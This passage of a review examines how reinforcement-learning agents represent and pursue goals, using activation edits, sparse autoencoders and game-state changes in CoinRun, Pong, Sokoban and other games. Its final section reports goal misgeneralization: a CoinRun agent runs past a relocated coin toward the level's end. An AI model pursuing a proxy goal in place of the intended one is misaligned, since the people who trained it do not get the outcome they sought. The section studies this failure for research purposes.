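Interventions showed more about what the shared channels do. In a cross-shaped maze with one item in each arm and no locks, the agent took the blue key first 93% of the time without intervention. Adding 4.8 to every activation in layer 4a made it take the green key first 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 made it take the red key first 52% of the time.

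The student suggests that strongly negative activations mark regions the agent still has to visit. When the agent collects an item, the activations around it rise to near zero. Over one episode, the average activation of one channel in layer 4a rose from −12.6 to −0.8. Raising the activations across the whole layer makes them resemble those from later in the game, when the blue key is gone. This explanation doesn't account for why lowering them leads to the red key, which the student also found puzzling.

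To test the explanation, the student set the activations to zero in three of the four arms. The maze didn't change, but the agent always went to the remaining arm. When the items switched places, the agent still avoided the regions with zeroed activations. Zeroing 13 of the 32 channels was enough. These channels seem to mark places worth visiting rather than particular keys.

In another test, the student set one activation in a single channel to various values, and the channel could draw the agent to different items depending on the value. However, most successful edits needed values well beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal play. These edits show how the later layers can respond to extreme activations, but not how the agent normally chooses an item. The test with blocked arms is better evidence because it set activations to zero, which is within the normal range.

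The student suggests that the maze agent has separate cheese channels because it has only one object to find, while an agent with several goals reuses its channels. The fixed order of the keys could also explain the difference. If blue always comes before green, the network can mark the next place to visit without keeping four separate maps. The diversity hypothesis would then apply to the order of the keys, which never varied even though the layouts did. Retraining the agent with the keys in random order would help decide between these explanations.

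### Channels for planned moves

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined a Sokoban agent whose network has three recurrent convolutional layers with 32 channels each. The network runs these layers three times before every move. The researchers inspected all 96 channels by hand and grouped them by what they represent.

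| What the channels represent | Number |
|---|---|
| Future moves of a box | 20 |
| Future moves of the agent | 10 |
| Future moves in two or more directions | 29 |
| The agent's next action | 8 |
| Positions of targets, boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No clear meaning | 21 |

Most of the readable channels represent plans. For example, a strong activation at one square of a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will later move right. Taufeeque and colleagues call the 59 channels in the first three rows "path channels".

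To check the grouping, they erased what a channel remembered from earlier timesteps but let the network recompute its activation from the current frame. This avoids some of the problems of setting an activation to zero, because the channel still produces fairly normal values. Erasing the memory of the 59 path channels lowered the share of puzzles the agent solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Doing the same to a random 37 of the path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

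They also edited the channels to make the agent choose a different move, in a test on 10,000 moves. Editing the box channels worked 86.3% of the time, and editing the agent channels worked 53.2% of the time. The agent channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, which lowers their success rate. Four more networks, trained from different random starts, had the same kinds of channels.

Objects still matter in this network, mostly as the starting points and limits of a plan. Early filters detect boxes and targets and activate the path channels next to them. Other filters then extend each path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which stop a path or erase its last few steps so that an alternative can replace it.

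If one applied NMF to these channels, again after separating positive and negative values, most of the directions would probably represent moves. The usual method of naming directions from their strongest examples would then no longer work, because the strongest examples of a "box right" direction could show empty floor that the box hasn't reached yet. To name the direction, one would have to compare its activations with what happens later, as Taufeeque and colleagues did. They could use some channels to predict moves more than ten steps ahead.

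Attribution maps would also be easy to misread. A direction might score highly on an empty square because a box is due to pass over it, and a viewer might conclude that the agent values the square itself. NMF could also merge the short-term and long-term channels for the same direction of movement. Keeping these channels separate lets the network plan for two boxes to cross the same square, one after the other.

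### Sparse autoencoders on Atari agents

In *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks' Effectiveness*, DuPlessie (2026) trained 24 DQN agents on Ms. Pac-Man and a sparse autoencoder for each one. The autoencoders read a dense layer with 512 units and had 2,048 features, of which 50 could be active at once. Between 70% and 85% of the features were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 2,500 games.

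This leaves about 300 to 600 live features, roughly as many as the layer has units. The autoencoders are designed for layers that represent far more patterns than they have units, and these results give little sign that this layer does. DuPlessie suggests that the game may not need more features, since the best agents tended to have similar numbers of dead ones. But dead features can also result from the way an autoencoder trains, so their number isn't a reliable measure of how much the agent represents.

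Having many dead features also makes the live ones harder to interpret. If 80% are dead, the 50 features active on each frame come from only about 410, so each live feature is active on 12% of frames on average. DuPlessie considers features active on more than about 10% of frames unlikely to be interpretable, although many individual features were below that limit.

DuPlessie's *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models* gives an interpretable example, feature 55, which was active on 1.05% of frames, when the player was moving left along the bottom of the screen. The feature raised the values of going up and of continuing left, and lowered the value of turning back. This effect was easy to calculate because the layer feeds directly into the action values.

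This feature describes a situation, not an object. The layer is dense, so each unit has one activation for the whole frame instead of one for each position. NMF on this layer might group units that are active in the same situations, but it couldn't show where a ghost is either.

An agent can even respond to objects without having learned any channels for them. The convolutional layers of Norton's agents were random and never trained to detect balls or aliens, but the later layers still learned to extract enough information to play better than chance. If NMF found no ball direction in one of the random layers, the agent could still be responding to the ball.

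The first dense layer of these agents used more of its 64 units in more complex games, with up to 11 active in Pong, 19 to 26 in Breakout and about 42 in Space Invaders. Agents with trainable convolutional layers used 55 to 64. But the number of active units doesn't show how many independent directions there are. In one comparison of a later layer, a trainable agent had 51 active units, but their activity had an effective dimensionality of only 3.6. A few combinations of units could summarise much of that activity, though none of them necessarily represented an object.

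Sparse features can also describe what an agent remembers. *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3* (Sobotka, 2025) used them to find memory circuits in an agent that learns a model of its environment. Edits based on these circuits changed the agent's behaviour as intended 90% of the time on average.

### Sparse autoencoders on robot policies

Researchers have also applied sparse autoencoders to networks that control robots from camera images and written instructions. These networks learned mainly by imitating demonstrations, so the results aren't direct evidence about reinforcement learning, but they raise the same question of whether a feature is general or memorised.

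*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Swann et al., 2026) reports that most features were active only in a narrow set of episodes or scenes. At most one in ten features was general, and in the network OpenVLA fewer than one in 200 was. At first sight, this resembles what happened in the CoinRun networks trained on too few levels.

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* argues that the result depends on how Swann and colleagues built their autoencoder, which they trained on activations averaged over all parts of the input. Averaging layer 2b in CoinRun this way would dilute a coin's response at one position among up to 1,024, and the overall look of the scene would dominate. The later study trained its autoencoders on each part of the input separately. It named features from a fixed list, such as "bowl grasped"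 or "gripper closing next", and kept a name only if it was at least 90% precise on new episodes.

With this method, the study found OpenVLA features whose names still fit with new starting positions and on a task the autoencoder wasn't trained on. No names for single units or random directions passed the same test, so NMF would be of little use in this layer if it mostly picked out single units, as it did in CoinRun. The names of the OpenVLA features also describe relations and decisions more than objects. For example, "bowl grasped" involves both the bowl and the gripper.

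The study then fixed features at high values while the robot moved in simulation. For 12 of 14 features named after movements in OpenVLA, the share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%. In another network, $\pi_{0.5}$, the features also controlled movement, but in the opposite direction from their names. One feature's name correctly described the movements it was normally active before, but strengthening the feature reduced the share of those movements from 36% to 6%, while random features left it at 48%.

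## Testing saliency claims by changing the game

Researchers often explain an agent's behaviour by watching it play with a saliency map drawn over the game. Atrey and colleagues checked how often anyone tests these explanations. They reviewed 90 papers that cited the main saliency methods and found 46 claims about agents in 11 of them. All 46 claims are based on reading the bright areas of a map as what the agent is focusing on, and 40 also include a proposed explanation of its behaviour. Only 3 came with further experimental evidence.

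Two of these tests changed the game. Annasamy and Sycara suspected that their Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so they added a pellet next to a path it had followed in training. The agent ignored the pellet and made its usual moves. In Space Invaders, they inverted a triangular formation of ships, and the agent kept shooting from the far left, although this no longer cleared the ships. The remaining case is the Seaquest agent that Rupprecht and colleagues watched run out of oxygen.

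The count depends heavily on one 2018 paper by Yang and colleagues, which made 17 of the 46 claims and tested none of them. Still, only 2 of the 11 papers tested a claim.

Some claims are also impossible to test as worded. *Graying the black box* proposed that a Seaquest agent notices a diver, misunderstands it as an enemy and shoots at it. Atrey and colleagues object that no clear observation could refute a "misunderstanding". A narrower claim would be testable, such as that the agent fires at divers as often as at enemies in the same positions.

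In 2025, Beylier and colleagues still found that studies typically draw saliency maps for a single agent on a few frames and interpret them by eye.

### Editing pixels and editing the game

Let $s$ be the state of the game (the position of every object, the score and so on) and let $G$ be the part of the program that draws the frame, so that $x = G(s)$. A saliency method that blurs the frame and a researcher who edits the game produce different kinds of altered frame:

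$$x' = \text{blur}(G(s)) \qquad\qquad x' = G(s')$$

Blurring the ball changes the frame but not the state $s$, so the next frame will show the ball again. The game usually could not draw the blurred frame from any state. When the researcher edits the state instead, the game draws the frame, and every later frame follows from the new state. The agent can then keep playing while the researcher measures its behaviour over hundreds of steps.

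Atrey and colleagues sort such changes into three classes, according to what they alter.

| Class | Pixels | Game state | Concept of interest | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | changed | same | same | adding noise that people can't see |
| Semantics-preserving | changed | changed | same | reflecting a symmetrical game |
| Fat-hand | changed | changed | changed | teleporting the player |

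In research on causality, a "fat-hand" intervention is one that unintentionally changes other things that matter. For example, teleporting the player to see how it reacts to one enemy also changes its distance from every other enemy. Whether an intervention counts as fat-hand depends on the question being asked. Sliding the whole wall of bricks sideways in Breakout preserves the concept "tunnel" but not "tunnel on the left".

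The table has no row for a change that deliberately alters the concept and leaves everything else alone, such as deleting one buzzsaw from a CoinRun level. It also classifies some useful tests as distortions. When the CoinRun researchers made buzzsaws invisible, the game state stayed the same, so this definition counts the change as a distortion. Yet most of the frames still looked ordinary, and the saws stayed invisible from one frame to the next.

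For their own tests, Atrey and colleagues used Toybox, a reimplementation of several Atari games in which researchers can set the position and properties of each object. They trained actor-critic agents on Breakout and Amidar, then made gradient, blur and object saliency maps of the same altered game states.

### Moving the tunnel in Breakout

Saliency maps for Breakout often highlight a tunnel through the brick wall, and a popular explanation is that agents learn to aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues argued that if this is true, moving the tunnel should move the highlighted area with it.

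They slid the bricks sideways by various distances. The tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. The paddle was on the right, so they also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left. They also reflected the brick pattern across the vertical axis, first alone and then together with the ball and paddle. The bright area didn't carry over to the new tunnel in either reflection. They concluded that the saliency depends on the location at least as much as on the tunnel.

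This refutes the claim that the agent responds the same way to any tunnel. The experiment measured only saliency, so it doesn't show what the agent does with the ball. Counting how often the ball enters a tunnel on the left and one on the right would test the aiming directly.

### Changing the score in Amidar

In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the player has to cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The on-screen score was often as salient as the player. The game is deterministic, so one possible explanation is that the agent has learned which move goes with which score, and uses the score to repeat a successful route.

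Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways and ran 50 samples of up to 1,000 timesteps for each. They then compared each altered run with the original and calculated the correlation between the differences in reward and in the score's saliency. The table gives the correlations for object maps.

| Displayed score | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 timesteps | 0.274 |
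| Replaced by a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 timesteps | 0.142 |
| Fixed at one number from 0 to 200 | 0.041 |
| Started at 3,000 and lowered by 1 to 20 at every timestep | 0.119 |

The agent earned less reward under all four changes, usually because it died early, but the saliency of the score stayed close to its original pattern. Even the largest correlation accounts for under 8% of the variance. For blur maps, the correlations were between −0.10 and −0.02.

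The paper's text describes all but one of the correlations for object maps as insignificant, but its table shows that three of the four are significant, all except the one for the fixed score. The discrepancy matters little, because a weak correlation can easily be significant over 1,000 timesteps, and neighbouring timesteps aren't independent. Some of the correlation may also come from how the researchers handled deaths. After a death, they set the saliency to zero and froze the reward, so both differed from the original run at the same time.

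The agent played worse when the score changed, so the score did influence it and the maps correctly highlighted it. But the maps couldn't show how the score influenced the agent. The score was about equally bright whether it helped or misled the agent, so you couldn't tell from its brightness that the agent was about to fail.

### Moving the enemies in Amidar

Enemies close to the player seemed brighter on the saliency maps, which suggested that the agent had learned to watch for nearby enemies to avoid them. Atrey and colleagues first recorded the distance and saliency of each of the five enemies over 1,000 frames of ordinary play. They then moved salient enemies closer to the player or farther away and measured the saliency again. If the explanation is right, distance and saliency should have a clearly negative correlation both in ordinary play and after the enemies are moved.

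| Enemy | Object map, ordinary play | Object map, enemy moved | Blur map, ordinary play | Blur map, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

In the object maps, moving the enemies had almost no effect on their saliency. The −0.298 for enemy 2 is probably a misprint for −0.030, since the paper's p-value of 0.35 fits −0.030 over 1,000 frames.

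The blur map results are less clear-cut than the paper's conclusion that an enemy's distance and salience are not correlated. In ordinary play, all five enemies were slightly more salient when they were close, as the explanation predicts. This pattern mostly vanished when the researchers moved the enemies, so something other than distance probably produced it. Only enemy 1 still had a statistically significant correlation, and it was weak. The gradient maps add little, because the paper reports exactly 0 for every slope, correlation and p-value after the enemies moved. A regression that finds no effect gives a high p-value, so these zeros look more like missing data.

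As in Breakout, the experiment tested the maps, not the agent's play, so the agent might avoid enemies well even if its maps don't show it. Researchers still draw similar conclusions from maps. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, describes an agent's policy in the Atari game Chopper Command based on a map that highlights only nearby opponents.

### Whether saliency has to follow the object

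Atrey and colleagues reason that a trained network no longer changes, so an agent that has learned a concept should show similar saliency on it wherever the game puts the object. But saliency depends on how much an object matters as well as on whether the network detects it. Suppose that a detector gives $d_p = 1$ at any position $p$ that contains an enemy and 0 elsewhere, and that the output adds up its responses:

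$$y = \sum_p w_p\, d_p$$

Deleting an enemy at position $p$ changes the output by $w_p$. If the enemy moves to position $q$, its saliency becomes $w_q$, even though the detector responds just as strongly there. In a good player, these weights should often differ. In CoinRun, a buzzsaw just ahead of the character should lower the value estimate much more than one the character has already passed.

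Expecting saliency to stay constant is reasonable when the change preserves everything that should matter to the output. Reflecting the Breakout bricks, ball and paddle together comes closest to this, because the reflected position should be about as good for the player as the original. Sliding only the bricks is a weaker test, since it also moves the tunnel relative to the ball. Even reflection can't rule out that the agent has learned something narrower, because an agent that always digs on one side could recognise a tunnel only there. Atrey and colleagues accept that an agent's concepts may differ from those people see in the game.

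The enemy experiment avoids this problem because saliency should change in it if the explanation is right. Its weakness is that the researchers measured distance by adding the horizontal and vertical distances in pixels, so an enemy in the next passage may count as close even if it needs a long detour to reach the player.

Attribution to hidden directions, which Atrey and colleagues didn't examine, lets researchers check detection and influence separately. The activation of the buzzsaw direction shows whether the network responds to the saw, and its attribution estimates how much that response affects the value. If a researcher moves the saw two squares, the activation should move with it. The attribution may grow, shrink or disappear, depending on how dangerous the saw is in its new position. If the activation stays where it was, the direction responds to something else, such as the platform.

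Their criticism still applies to the names of the directions, which a person chooses by looking at examples. "The value fell because the network saw a buzzsaw" is the same kind of claim as the 40 claims in the survey.

### A claim that could turn out false

Atrey and colleagues recommend writing every explanation in one form:

$$X \text{ is salient} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the agent has learned } R, \text{ resulting in } B$$

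Here $X$ is a set of things in the game, $R$ is something the network represents and $B$ is a behaviour. Specifying all three makes it clearer what evidence would count against the claim.

For the CoinRun direction labelled "enemy moving left", $X$ could be enemies moving left, $R$ a direction in layer 2b that responds to the enemy's body, and $B$ jumping over the enemy or waiting for it to pass. The direction might instead respond to the white trail behind the enemy. Two changes to the game would distinguish between these explanations.

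| Change to the game | If the direction responds to the body | If it responds to the trail |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the trail, keep the enemy | activation stays | activation falls |
| Remove the enemy, keep the trail | activation falls | activation stays |

Both changes might lower the activation, because the network may need the trail to detect which way the enemy is walking. A better label would then be "enemy with a trail on its right".

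The behaviour needs a separate test because the agent might avoid enemies using other channels. One could count deaths on levels without trails and compare them with deaths after removing the direction from the network. If deaths rise sharply in both cases, and the activation falls when the trail disappears, the trail probably helps keep the agent alive.

### Editing Atari games through their memory

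CoinRun's source code is public, so a researcher can rewrite the game. The Atari games' source code isn't public, but an emulator gives access to the console's memory. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2023) worked out which memory cells hold each object's properties, such as its position and colour, so their program, *OCAtari*, can list the objects on every frame without analysing the image.

A year later, *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml et al., 2024) used the same knowledge to write to the memory. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars, and setting them all to 0 turns every car black. Finding the right cell to change takes some investigation. In Pong, cells 21 and 50 both hold the position of the opponent's paddle, but the game overwrites any change to cell 50 at the next timestep, so only a change to cell 21 moves the paddle.

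*HackAtari* began with 50 variations on 16 games and had more than 224 on 33 games by 2025. *JAXtari* (2026) rebuilds Atari-style games in JAX, a library for fast parallel computing. Researchers can change the rules, movements or graphics in the source code instead of searching the game's memory for the right cell to alter. As with Toybox, results apply to the rebuilt game, which may differ slightly from the original.

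### The opponent's paddle in Pong

The computer opponent in Pong moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below, so an agent could position its own paddle by watching the opponent instead of the ball. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) raised this possibility. Its agents learned to win sooner against an opponent that always followed the ball than against one that followed it only half the time, but they seemed likely to do worse against other opponents.

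In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) studied agents that receive a list of objects and choose moves through a decision tree, so people can read directly which objects determine a move. In the example they show, the tree based the move on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 0.996. An agent that follows the opponent is therefore almost indistinguishable from one that follows the ball during ordinary play.

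To break the link, the researchers made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. Agents trained on ordinary Pong, including ones that see only pixels, fell to the level of random play. Yet the saliency maps of the pixel-based agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which seem like sensible things to track. The maps correctly showed that the opponent's paddle mattered, but viewers would expect that and see nothing wrong. A hidden direction labelled "opponent's paddle" could mislead people in the same way.

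When the researchers deleted the opponent from the list of objects and retrained the decision-tree agent, it learned to play whether or not the opponent was visible. This shows that the ball alone provides enough information to play, so agents that rely on the opponent don't need to.

In another variation, the opponent stays still after it returns the ball, so its position can't be used to predict where the ball is going. In the *HackAtari* experiments by Delfosse and colleagues, this change lowered the average score of PPO agents trained on ordinary Pong from 16.0 to −12.6. Scores run from −21 to 21, and random play gets −20.1. PPO agents trained on the new version reached 18.1, so it isn't too hard to learn. People averaged −13.7 before the change and −12.2 after it, though these averages may come from as few as three players.

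In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with six kinds of agent, including the DQN variants C51, i-DQN and M-DQN, and IMPALA, an actor-critic method.

| Agent | Ordinary Pong | Opponent stays still |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
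| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

They measure a change relative to random play. If $M$ is the agent's score, $R$ is the score of random play, and a prime marks the changed game, then

$$\text{change} = \frac{(M' - R') - (M - R)}{|M - R|}$$

If a random player scores −20.1 in both versions of the game, PPO lost about 87% of its lead over random play and IMPALA lost about 10%. PPO therefore still returned the ball slightly more often than a random player, perhaps because its decisions depended a little on the ball.

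It isn't clear why IMPALA did so well. Blüml and colleagues suggest its way of collecting data and its smoother updates as possible reasons, and elsewhere they suggest its larger network, but they didn't vary these one at a time. Still, an agent trained on ordinary Pong need not end up following the opponent.

These scores are strong evidence that most of the agents need the opponent to behave as it did in training. They are weaker evidence about how the pixel-based agents use the opponent's paddle, because an opponent that suddenly freezes might confuse an agent for other reasons. A more specific test would shift that paddle by 10, 20 and 30 pixels while the ball approaches. An agent that copies the opponent should miss in the direction of the shift, and by more as the shift grows.

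### When a simpler game lowers the score

An agent may fail on a changed game only because the new game is harder. Blüml and colleagues therefore looked for changes that make games easier, or at least no harder. They had over 120 people each practise one of 15 games, play it for 15 minutes, and then play a variation of it for another 15. People scored higher on 13 of the variations and lower on two, Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man. Most agents did much worse on the variations, and even IMPALA lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games.

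Some of the changes affect only one kind of object, so they are useful for checking a saliency map. The next table gives scores before and after several of these changes.

| Change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout: all bricks red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Space Invaders: shields 1 pixel to the right | 4,173 → 1,314 | 1,406 → 1,533 | 11,514 → 10,415 |
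| Space Invaders: shields 3 pixels to the right | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |

In Breakout, the colour of the ball and paddle mattered far more than the colour of the bricks. The DQN result differs from that of Beylier and colleagues, whose DQN agents, at some points in training, lost nearly all their reward when the bricks changed colour. The two studies used different agents and possibly different colours, so a finding about one DQN agent may not hold for another.

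Moving the shields in Space Invaders by one pixel is an almost purely semantics-preserving change that people might not notice, but it made DQN lose about two thirds of its score. A saliency map could correctly highlight the shields without showing a viewer that the agent depends on their exact position.

The Kangaroo result needs a different explanation, because removing the monkeys took away the main source of reward along with the danger. The player is a mother kangaroo who has to climb to her joey, but punching monkeys earns more points than reaching it. Without monkeys, an agent that has learned to stay at the bottom and punch can't score. Its low score therefore doesn't show that it failed to recognise anything.

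It is also doubtful that this version is easier for a learning agent. In the earlier *HackAtari* experiments, PPO agents trained from the start on Kangaroo without enemies scored 0 as well, probably because they never reached the joey and so never received a reward to learn from. In Pong, however, agents trained on the changed game scored as high as those trained on the original. Pong is therefore better evidence, because the fall in score can't come from the difficulty of the new game.

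## The CoinRun agent's coin feature and its actual goal

*Understanding RL Vision* found that coins usually had positive attributions to the value function. This doesn't show that the agent was heading for the coin, because an agent that ran to the long wall at the end of each level would have earned the same reward. Finding out which goal the agent had learned requires moving the coin somewhere else.

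### Moving the coin

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent with PPO on 100,000 levels of the Procgen version of CoinRun, with the coin always at the end. They then tested it on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agent still handled obstacles competently, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. In the paper's 2022 revision, Langosco and colleagues report the same behaviour across ten random seeds.

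jbkjr and Langosco also ran the published 2020 network in the altered game. It did the same as their own agent, collecting the coin only when it happened to run into it. They gave no counts. Replying under their post, Jacob Hilton of the 2020 study agreed that the agent is best described as trying to reach the end of the level.

An agent can collect many coins without aiming for them. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, and its agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline program that switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down-right got it in 55.50%. The 3.63-point difference could come entirely from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Without the baseline, 59% might look like partial success at learning to follow the coin.

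Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, the rate at which an agent would collect an invisible coin. Even agents trained only with the coin at the end of the level missed a visible coin less often than they would have missed an invisible one. Seeing the coin may therefore have influenced their moves somewhat, though not enough to make them pursue it reliably.

The coin's position on the screen may matter too. Coins never appeared in the left half of a frame during training, so the 2020 network's dense layers were never trained to respond to a coin behind the character. A fairer test of whether the agent follows coins would place one ahead of the character, on a platform just off the direct route.

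### What "goal" means here

Langosco and colleagues call this failure goal misgeneralization, and they define it by behaviour. Let $\tau$ be a record of what the agent observed and did. They compare two explanations of it:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R) \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

$p_{\text{agt}}$ is the probability of $\tau$ if the agent was pursuing a reward function, averaged over possible reward functions $R$. $p_{\text{dev}}$ instead averages over "devices" $d$, which are fixed rules for responding to observations without any goal. The weights $\eta$ are how plausible each reward function or device was beforehand. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the new environment and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is, on average, larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$.

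Langosco and colleagues calculated how well explanations with and without a goal fitted paths through a simple grid. One path led to the goal's old location instead of its new one. Its negative log probability was 14.1 under the goal-directed explanation and 30 under the other, so the path was about eight million times as probable under the first. For a path that wandered at random after an unfamiliar start, the figures were 72 and 69, so the explanation without a goal fitted slightly better. They didn't do this calculation for CoinRun, and they say it soon becomes intractable in large environments.

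Under this definition, an agent can have a goal that its network doesn't represent explicitly. Saying that the agent's goal is the end of the level is a prediction about where it will run. That prediction can be correct even if the coin raises the value estimate, which is a fact about one step in the network's calculation.

### A few randomly placed coins

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels, varying the share of those levels from 0 to 20%. At 2%, the agents already missed the coin much less often. The paper plots the rates but doesn't print them; adamShimi, commenting on jbkjr and Langosco's post, read the original chart as a fall to about a third. adamShimi also noticed that agents died or got stuck more often when random coins were more common. He guessed that a few such levels might teach an agent that running right isn't enough without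 making it good at anything else.

The share of levels with a randomly placed coin matters because it affects how much reward an agent loses by only running right. If the coin is always at the end, running right and following the coin earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favour either. If 2% of levels have a random coin, and an agent running right hits 55.5% of those by accident, it misses the coin in roughly $0.02 \times 0.445 = 0.9\%$ of all levels. An agent that follows the coin can avoid this small loss, and PPO has many millions of timesteps to learn that behaviour.

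An agent can learn to pursue the coin even if the coin's position varies over only part of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper despite its similar title, replicated the original result and then trained an agent with coins placed anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level. This agent also went for coins elsewhere. In the maze game, however, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region at the top right, enlarging the region step by step, and the agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

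### The policy and the value function

The 2020 attributions were computed for the value function, whose output could have depended on the coin even if the policy's actions did not. Langosco and colleagues tested the value function and the policy separately to check this.

Across 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin, the value function's average output was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere. The coin made no discernible difference at any stage. An accurate value estimate would have depended strongly on the coin in some cases. If the coin is ten steps ahead and the end of the level is 200 steps away, the discounted reward is $0.999^{10} \approx 0.99$ for an agent that takes the coin, while an estimate based on reaching the end would be $0.999^{200} \approx 0.82$. The coin could still raise the estimate in some images and lower it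 in others, with the effects canceling out in the averages.

They also made attribution maps from the gradient of the value estimate with respect to the pixels. The wall at the end was at least as bright as the coin. As in the 2020 study, some scores had odd signs, such as the occasional positive score for a buzzsaw, so the researchers looked only at the size of the scores. They concluded that the maps alone could suggest that the wall was more important than the coin, but could not show that the coin was unimportant. The support for that stronger claim came from comparing images with and without a coin.

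To test the policy, the researchers changed the game so that the character could pass through the wall at the end. The value estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin would normally be. An agent trying to reach the state with the highest value would have stopped there or come back, but this one kept moving right through the wall all 114 times it got there. The researchers concluded that the policy had learned to move right, while the value function had learned to assign high value to being at the wall.

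The permeable wall is good evidence that the policy wasn't aiming for the wall. It is weaker evidence about what the agent was doing beyond the wall, because training never included such frames and moving right may just be the agent's most common action. Either way, the value function didn't reliably indicate how the agent would behave, even though it shared its convolutional layers with the policy. An attribution could therefore be completely accurate about the value function and still misidentify the agent's goal.

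### Repeating the 2020 analysis with moved coins

Before those tests, jbkjr and Langosco had applied the 2020 study's tools to the altered game. When the coin was placed randomly, its positive attribution generally disappeared.

The researchers computed new NMF directions from the altered game, but none picked out coins alone, and they called their results on directions inconclusive. They suggested that how the network detects coins depends on the context. The false coin in the 2020 study, which was next to a wall, fits this suggestion.

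The team thought a plot of the value estimate over one altered episode was clearer. The estimate may have risen slightly at the coin, but it rose far more when the wall at the end came into view. One episode is little evidence, and adamShimi asked whether the team had tried several. The later comparison of 950 images provides broader evidence for the team's own agent, but that agent, unlike the 2020 network, had residual connections.

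In his reply, Hilton accepted the finding about behaviour but questioned how much the new attributions showed. He first pointed out that the altered game was based on the Procgen version of CoinRun, which has no velocity squares in the top left corner, while the 2020 network had trained on the original. The network therefore faced two changes at once, and the missing squares directly affected the coin direction, which also responds to the horizontal velocity square.

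Hilton also pointed out that jbkjr and Langosco had used the altered game both to choose the directions and to calculate the attributions. The original coin direction might still have had some positive attribution, but too little for NMF to select it. NMF minimises squared error, so if the coin's attribution falls from 0.03 to 0.01, its contribution to the sum of squares falls to a ninth, and a stronger pattern can take its place among the few directions. Hilton proposed keeping the directions from the ordinary game and calculating only the attributions on the altered one.

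A real drop in the coin's attribution could occur because the early layers respond less to a coin in an unfamiliar place, or because the later layers make less use of an unchanged response. Hilton thought both were probably involved. He also warned that coins can dominate a direction's strongest examples even if the direction gives them little weight.

### How to find out why the attribution fell

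The coin direction was close to a single channel, so its attribution at one position is roughly that channel's activation multiplied by the output's average sensitivity to the channel along the path. A fall in either factor could have reduced the attribution. The table shows three invented cases in which moving the coin reduces the attribution by the same amount.

| Case | Activation | Average sensitivity | Attribution |
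|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the end | 4 | 0.010 | 0.04 |
| Moved coin, weaker detection | 1 | 0.010 | 0.01 |
| Moved coin, less use of the detection | 4 | 0.0025 | 0.01 |
| Moved coin, some of each | 2 | 0.005 | 0.01 |

A good test would use the original version of the game, with its velocity squares, and keep the directions from ordinary play. The researcher would prepare pairs of frames with the coin at the same place on the screen and the end wall in view in only one. If the two frames are identical within the patch that a position in layer 2b draws on, the activation at that position must be the same in both, so any difference in attribution must come from the later layers. The researcher could then move the wall into the patch to see whether the early layers depend on it.

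The researcher could also copy the coin's activations from an ordinary frame into the frame with the moved coin and run the later layers again. If weak detection was the problem, the value estimate should rise. If it hardly changes, the later layers aren't using those activations in this setting. Measuring the change in the difference between two action logits would show whether the coin affects the choice of action.

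"Understanding RL Vision" (2020) doesn't report removing the coin direction. Removing it in ordinary levels would reveal little, because an agent that runs right will reach the coin without seeing it. In levels where the coin has been moved, one could check whether the agent collects it less often after the edit. The edit should leave the top left corner unchanged, because the agent gets information about its speed there.

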